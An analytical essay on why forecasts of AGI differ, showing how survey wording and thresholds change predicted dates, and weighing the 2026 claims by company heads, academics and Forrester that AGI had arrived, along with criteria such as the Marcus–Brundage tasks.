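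The physical-work explanation fits poorly with the occupations people named. They most often chose computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, and no manual trade was among the five most popular categories. It is more plausible that people misread the instruction about adoption, because careful readers do too. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the full-automation estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly rules out deployment as a requirement. Naming a hard case first may also matter. People who have just thought of the job they expect machines to learn last have a vivid reason to choose a late date, while those asked about "every task" may think of an ordinary one.

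The wording of a question can also change the predicted date when the threshold stays the same. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a given probability, and the other half gave the probability they expected by a given year. For machines doing every task, the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, allows that purists might see such effects as a reason to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

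He would still combine the answers. He treats tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and gets a median of 2073, partly because he also averages the curves differently. He prefers a single result because readers otherwise choose one of the two, mostly the earlier one. He found seven papers that cited either date from the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both. AI Impacts had also given only the date for tasks in its own headline. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, acknowledged that the date she gave was "biasedly not including" the answers on full automation.

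The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues changed the threshold itself. The median respondent saw an even chance of machines automating 90% of current human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50, so the predicted wait doubled when the threshold rose from 90% to 99%. In the later AI Impacts surveys, replacing "task" with "occupation" roughly quadrupled the predicted wait, although the two definitions mean nearly the same thing.

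### Forecasts current in 2026

Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 is 23 years earlier than Cotra's 2052, but both could be right because they used different thresholds. Kurzweil was predicting when a machine would pass a conversation test, while Cotra was predicting when AI would transform the economy. Forecasts made in 2026 use thresholds that are at least as varied.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the spring 2026 round, in which a system counted as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts'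 median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Assuming that human-level machine intelligence will arrive before 2100 makes the median date earlier. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Their overall chance of arrival by 2050 is only 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so their median date without the assumption is later than 2050.

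The panel's date is also later than the 2042 that AI Impacts got for every task, and the difference in thresholds doesn't obviously explain why. Leaving out physical work should make the panel's threshold easier to meet, but comparing machines with better workers should make it harder. The panel also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, when machines could do considerably more. The two groups probably expect different rates of progress.

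Metaculus allows a cleaner comparison, because its users forecast when two different thresholds will be met on the same site. One question is about "weakly general" AI and the other is about the "first general" AI system. For each, a single system must pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general" | "First general" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | A Turing test at the standard of the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour test with judges trying to expose it, including images and audio |
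| Language or knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on a set of questions covering 57 subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |
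| Forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The predicted date for the harder list is about four years later. A system has to pass every test on it, so the date depends mostly on whichever test it passes last. Metaculus forecasters had earlier expected a system to pass a long, adversarial Turing test in May 2029, and language models already averaged above 90% on the knowledge questions by 2024. Much of the wait until 2032 is therefore probably for a robot that can build the car. Even so, Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on Metaculus's criteria fell from fifty years to five, including for the version that requires robotics.

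The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates, and their thresholds are the loosest. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports. A machine could be better than almost all humans at surgery without being better than any surgeon, and it could fail at some tasks and still meet the threshold. Shortly before, Elon Musk, who heads xAI, had said that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used a more specific milestone, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI that "could autonomously build its own successor", according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

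A forecaster can also give separate dates for when AI will be able to do jobs and when it will actually do them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI. Adding the two middle estimates puts widespread use at roughly 2044, a decade after AGI, even though both dates rest on the same view of the technology.

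### Moving the threshold without new evidence

A forecaster may announce a new date because the evidence has changed or because the threshold has. In April 2026 the AI Futures team brought forward its dates for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. One reason was that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, had lowered his estimate of the METR time horizon such a system would need from three years to one.

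The team estimated that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which take six or seven months. That part of the change comes from a new opinion about what programmers' work requires, not from improvement in the models.

This invented example separates the two causes. In it, a model can now do 12-hour tasks, and a working year is 2,000 hours. The table shows the number of months until a model reaches the threshold.

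| Horizon required | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three working years | 45 | 36 |
| One working year | 37 | 30 |

A forecaster who moves from the top left to the bottom right brings the date forward by 15 months. Lowering the threshold alone would have saved eight, and faster growth alone nine. (The two savings overlap, because each doubling that the forecaster no longer needs would have been a shorter one.)

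The team's next update relied less on time horizons, since it was unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. The team instead preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their unaided speed, that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. At that rate, the gain would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. The team's full model puts the requirement at 32 times, which adds only about four months. Brendan Halstead, another member, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

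In the same update, the team also decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it down. It hadn't been consistent about this before. A forecast that excludes such delays will give an earlier date than one that includes them, even with the same threshold and evidence.

AI Impacts kept its definitions the same from survey to survey, so changes in its dates are easier to interpret. The predicted date for machines being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues also surveyed more venues in 2023 but found that this made no notable difference, so the evidence, or at least the respondents' impression of it, must have changed. Yet the dates for the 32 specific tasks in both the 2022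 and 2023 surveys moved by only one year on average. Respondents seem to have become much more optimistic about machines in general without expecting particular abilities much sooner, which is another sign that they don't derive the general date from their dates for particular tasks.

The threshold can even change how much progress seems to have happened already. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Anthropic grades its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic estimates that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of this work. Its August 2026 figure for the next level up, where Claude leads under human supervision, was 26%. Whether the company has passed the halfway mark depends on which level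 counts as "substantially automated".

### How much can wording explain?

Even people who answered an identical question in the 2023 survey disagreed enormously. Adamczewski gives the raw answers of those who named a year for a 50% chance:

| | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Every occupation | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |

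The median predicted wait is 3.5 times as long for occupations as for tasks. Respondents near the late end of the range predict a wait seven times as long as those near the early end for tasks, and ten times as long for occupations.

We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much the choice of question matters. If the waits follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the two questions count equally, the choice of question accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and differences between people answering the same question account for about three quarters. Those differences aren't purely disagreement about progress, because two people can read "every task" differently.

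Individual forecasters are also very unsure of their own answers, and agreeing on a definition would not remove that uncertainty or their disagreement with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across all the Forecasting Research Institute's questions, about half the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

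Wording may explain more of the gap between the panel and the company heads, whose thresholds differ more. The panel's 2050 was 24 years away when it answered. If its strict definition doubled the wait, as going from 90% to 99% of tasks did in 2018, a looser definition would put the date at about 2038. If it quadrupled the wait, as using the word "occupation" did, the date would be about 2032. Amodei's latest date was 2027. On these assumptions, different thresholds could account for between half and four fifths of the 23 years between 2027 and 2050, and the rest would be disagreement about progress. The upper figure is generous because it assumes that loosening the definition would have as large an effect as the biggest wording effect in the surveys.

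Independent evidence supports the view that the disagreement about progress is real. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. Many of those forecasts concern specific events that don't depend on a definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

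Some disagreement is about whether existing machines already count as AGI, and it can persist even when researchers are given the same definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, while 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

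## Did any threshold set in advance settle the claims of 2026?

No threshold set in advance settled the 2026 claims that AGI had arrived. Most of the people who made these claims either chose a definition as they did so or gave none. The main exception is the consultancy Forrester, whose *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the firm says it published in August 2025.

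| 2026 | Who | Claim | Criterion given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the year | Sequoia, an investment firm | AGI is here | "The ability to figure things out" |
| February | Four academics, in *Nature* | AGI is here | Almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, with no exact line |
| Spring | Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | AGI has been achieved | An AI agent creates an app worth a billion dollars, if only briefly |
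| September | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | The "AGI era" has begun | None |
| September | Huang again | "AGI has arrived" | None |
| September | Forrester | "Competent AGI" has arrived | Learning skills, collaborating and building tools |
| November | Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship | "Almost" AGI | As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer |
| November | Elon Musk | Superintelligence has arrived | None |

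### The claim in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics, made the most careful argument. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments.) They start by informally defining a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It needs ability in several domains (breadth) and strong performance in each (depth).

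They don't offer a pass mark. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They prefer to reason from clear cases: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test.
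2. Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

They conclude that leading language models have reached the first two levels, which is already more than we require of a person before calling them intelligent. We don't doubt a neighbour's intelligence because she makes mistakes or can't do chemistry. This is a fair reply to critics who demand perfection, but it can't date the arrival of AGI, because a clear case shows that a threshold has been passed without showing when. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already claimed in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema), that the models of that time would be recognised as the first true examples of AGI. Someone who accepted both arguments would agree that AGI exists but still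 not know whether a forecast of 2025 had come true.

The definition also creates a problem within the argument. Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, found this puzzling because Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by what humans can do. They could have excluded physical tasks at the start, as other definitions do, but the exclusion would then have been a choice rather than a discovery about intelligence.

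The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, finds three faults in the definition. It is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. It is too broad, because a clever imitation would satisfy it, just as fool's gold satisfies "a yellowish metal". It also lists abilities that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics, without defining intelligence itself. Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He holds that computers only simulate this, however good their answers, because they process symbols by their physical form and not by their meaning.

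A forecaster can avoid the circularity by listing the tasks instead of calling them cognitive. The complaint about imitation is harder to answer, because it applies to every performance threshold. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, gives the example of a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible message, which would converse perfectly without being intelligent. If that is the objection, no test result could have settled the dispute, and critics would need evidence about how the machine works.

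Other critics say that Chen and colleagues switched concepts. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues' claim depends on weakening this to success at known tasks. The history of the term only partly supports these critics. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the physicist who invented the term, presumably Mark Gubrud, had recently said that AGI was already here.

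### What the company leaders meant

Sequoia's definition was the loosest. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Briggs quotes the firm's admission that such an imprecise definition "will not settle any philosophical debates". It is also too loose to settle a bet on whether AGI has arrived, because a program that finds its way out of a maze has figured something out and would therefore qualify.

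Huang's spring criterion was more concrete. R&D World reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, and that he was thinking of an AI agent whose app goes viral, is worth a billion dollars and then fades away. Anyone could check whether this had happened. But one lucky app would show little about the range of things a machine can do, and Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. In an interview the article also reports, Brockman put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He expected that within a couple of years AI would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though it would still be much better at some than at others.

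OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Three days later, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that the post also cited the Nvidia hardware used to train Astra. The AGI Society notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

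Brockman's remark in the spring can serve as the missing criterion. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A system that fails more than a quarter of such tasks doesn't seem able to do nearly all of them, but one would need to know how people score on the same test before counting this against Astra.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded to Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as complaining that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, said Astra was not AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by, but the lack of a definition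 is a better reason to withhold judgment than to say Astra is not AGI.

Goertzel, who had helped popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer required anyone to decide whether AGI had arrived.

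By November the claims were about superintelligence. On 20 November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post.

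The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes his remark that robots can't match an eight-year-old. These limits are compatible with the proof that impressed Musk, which no person had managed. LeCun was unimpressed because machines still couldn't do things that nearly everyone can, and neither man had stated which tasks should count.

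In December, Altman made another claim without a threshold, predicting that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

### Two claims with criteria

Forrester defines AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, with the first, "competent" AGI, arriving between 2026 and 2030. In September it judged that Astra had reached this stage. Astra had written its own programming libraries while solving the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which counts as building tools. It had also learned during the session, though it kept nothing afterwards. Forrester calls collaboration "the thin leg", because models can ask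 questions to clarify a goal but don't build the shared understanding that colleagues have.

If Forrester did publish these criteria when it says it did, it deserves credit for committing itself in advance. But its first stage, "competent", is much easier to reach than its definition of AGI, which requires autonomy across domains. A competent system only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, so Astra could count as AGI without the autonomy or breadth in Forrester's own definition. The firm also concedes that Astra barely passes the threshold for two of the three abilities, and it gives no numbers an outsider could use to check this. Forrester both wrote and applied the criteria, and it offers its clients guidance sessions on the result.

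In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by contrast, Mollick chose his definition for the occasion, then tried Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on a series of long jobs and concluded that it fell short. Fable turned a small keyboard into a games console on the first attempt. It wrote a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he didn't test whether it could run the business. Its research paper had a clever design but ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with new analysis and never cut anything.

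Mollick's definition requires a system to be as good as most experts at most tasks. Someone who read "most" strictly might have decided that a model with such results met it. Mollick withheld the label because the model does badly at some part of many tasks, and his definition doesn't specify whether that is enough to fail.

### Astra and the older tests

Unlike Forrester, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that many people had proposed over the decades. It stated that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The tests it considered included Turing's imitation game, psychological tests, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Robot Student Test, as well as benchmarks for video games, robots, scientific discovery and driving.

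Few of the older proposals have results from Astra itself. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. That evidence would be reasonable support if newer models kept all the abilities of older ones, but a newer chatbot can be worse at passing for human.

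Most of the direct results come from recent benchmarks. Besides its scores on ARC-AGI-3, Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, using tools. OpenAI reported 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The benchmarks' developers didn't say what score across all of them would count as human-level intelligence, so these results can't settle whether Astra has reached it.

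The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof itself therefore shouldn't count as evidence that Astra is AGI, though it might count as evidence that OpenAI has AGI.

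### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

One list in the comparison does have a pass mark. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up ten tasks at the end of 2024 for a bet on where AI would be at the end of 2027. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality. In brief, the tasks are:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
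3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
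9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus cited these criteria in his reply to Huang. Forrester discusses them but doesn't count how many Astra had met. Any count would depend on the judges, since words like "persuasive" leave room for opinion. The evidence of late 2026 is clearest for the tenth task. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the Riemann proof existed in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is impressive for one proof, but the task covers proofs in general. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the fourth task, although its puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games.

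Whether the ninth has been met is debatable. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a discovery of the highest rank, but Claude worked with a mathematician, so the judges would have to decide how much the mathematician contributed. Zvi describes AI systems as remarkably bad at writing, so the seventh and eighth seem far from being met.

These three tasks matter more than the others because a machine that did the remaining seven would still be one short of passing. To pass, it must do something at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, which almost no human could do. A machine could therefore equal most people at nearly everything and still fail, so Forrester is right that the list partly describes superintelligence.

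### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts. Forrester complains that independent experts keep raising the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that people with commercial interests have lowered it by defining AGI as success on benchmarks or as economically useful work. Musser's history supports both complaints. For decades, researchers moved the boundary after each advance so that machines still fell short of it, and now AI companies are trying to remove it.

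Forrester's example is Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the ten tasks. The tasks are older than that definition, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra. But a critic with two standards on record can cite whichever one the machine hasn't met. Marcus could have prevented the suspicion that he did this by announcing beforehand which one he would use.

It is reasonable to change a test after a machine passes it if passing turned out not to show what people had expected, but not if they merely dislike the result. Chess is a clear case of a reasonable change, because after Deep Blue beat Kasparov anybody could confirm that it could do nothing else. Poggio's doubts about the image-description program are harder to judge. To justify them, he would have had to name an ability he expected to come with describing images and show that the program lacked it.

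A second test can help show whether a critic who rejects the first is moving the goalposts. Suppose people who score 90 on a test of 100 tasks usually score about 85 on a second set of 100. A machine scores 90 on the first set, and a critic then says the test was never any good. If the machine scores 84 on the second set, the first score meant the same thing for the machine as it does for people, and the critic is moving the goalposts. If the machine scores 30, the critic has found a real fault in the test.

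The critic must not choose the second set of tasks by looking for the machine's failures. Walsh would probably be proved right, but a determined examiner could also find a hundred simple things that any particular professor can't do. One remedy is to have someone else draw the tasks at random from a range agreed before the test.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Consistent with this, ARC Prize called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalisation" and added that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. However, Semafor had also reported the organisation as saying that the test would provide a warning when true AGI arrived. That fits ARC Prize's later caution only if the warning may come before AGI does, and ARC Prize hadn't said how long before.

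Someone who revises a test honestly can also acknowledge that a machine passed the test they set in 2019, explain why they now think it was a poor one, and apply the new test to later machines. Revisions are more suspicious if most people would fail the new test, or if every revision makes the test harder.

### A vague destination

People worked towards AGI for decades without agreeing on what it was, and this seldom caused trouble. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving explains why by comparing the work to a long drive, where a vague destination is enough at first. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London can start by heading south and needs an address only at the edge of London.

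The two Metaculus questions on AGI show the same effect. Their forecast dates, August 2028 and October 2032, were about 39 and 43 years away at the start of 1990, so the choice of list would have changed the wait by roughly a tenth. The dates are about two and six years away as of July 2026, so the choice now triples the wait.

Irving's comparison explains why arguments about definitions intensified as machines improved. It doesn't show that precise thresholds were unnecessary earlier, because the abilities grouped together as "London" may not arrive together. By November 2026, machines could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't drive a car in all conditions. Nobody could have known how large such gaps would be without knowing which abilities the technology would acquire first.

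### A framework for judging AGI claims

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones published a procedure for grading existing definitions of AGI. A judge rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. The table gives his grades for two definitions: the popular idea that AGI means outperforming people across cognitive tasks, and the definition in OpenAI's charter.

| Criterion | Question for the judge | Outperforming people | OpenAI's charter |
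| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testability | Could competent evaluators agree on whether a system has met it? | Partial | Partial |
| Generality | Does it require a broad range of tasks fixed beforehand, or success in unprepared conditions? | Low | Partial |
| Autonomy | Does it state whether the machine must set its own goals? | Low | Partial |
| Comparison | Does it specify which people, or what other standard? | Low | Partial |
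| Stability | Does the same rule give comparable results over time? | Unstable | Partial |

He refuses to add the grades into one score, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose. On the autonomy criterion, for example, a definition gets a good grade whether it requires machines to set their own goals or says they don't need to. It gets a bad grade only if it doesn't address the question, because an evaluator then can't tell whether answers to a user's prompts should count.

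Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under Google DeepMind's levels, the psychological battery or Chollet's measure of skill learning. It could not be settled under definitions based on work without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He used sources from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on Chollet's puzzles solved 24%, and the result for skill learning might be different after Astra. He also did all the selecting and grading himself, and says other people need to repeat the procedure before anyone can call the framework validated.

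A separate audit covers the people behind a definition. Besides the authorship, interests, certification and outside checks already described, he wants a record of who approves any change and who represents the people it affects. He doesn't think an interest in the outcome proves a definition wrong. He also doesn't think a government solves the problem by taking over the definition, because a ministry or a favoured national company could bend it as easily as a foreign laboratory could.

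The framework is of limited use to forecasters because Aguilera Briones designed it for public verdicts that trigger laws, contracts or investment. He acknowledges that definitions tied to measurable trends would be better for forecasting, even if they made poor public standards. METR's time horizon, for example, might suit a forecaster but be a bad basis for a contract.

Public verdicts may soon need an audit like his. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such an agreement would need a threshold for every step and somebody to decide when a model had crossed one. The companies have an obvious interest in that decision.
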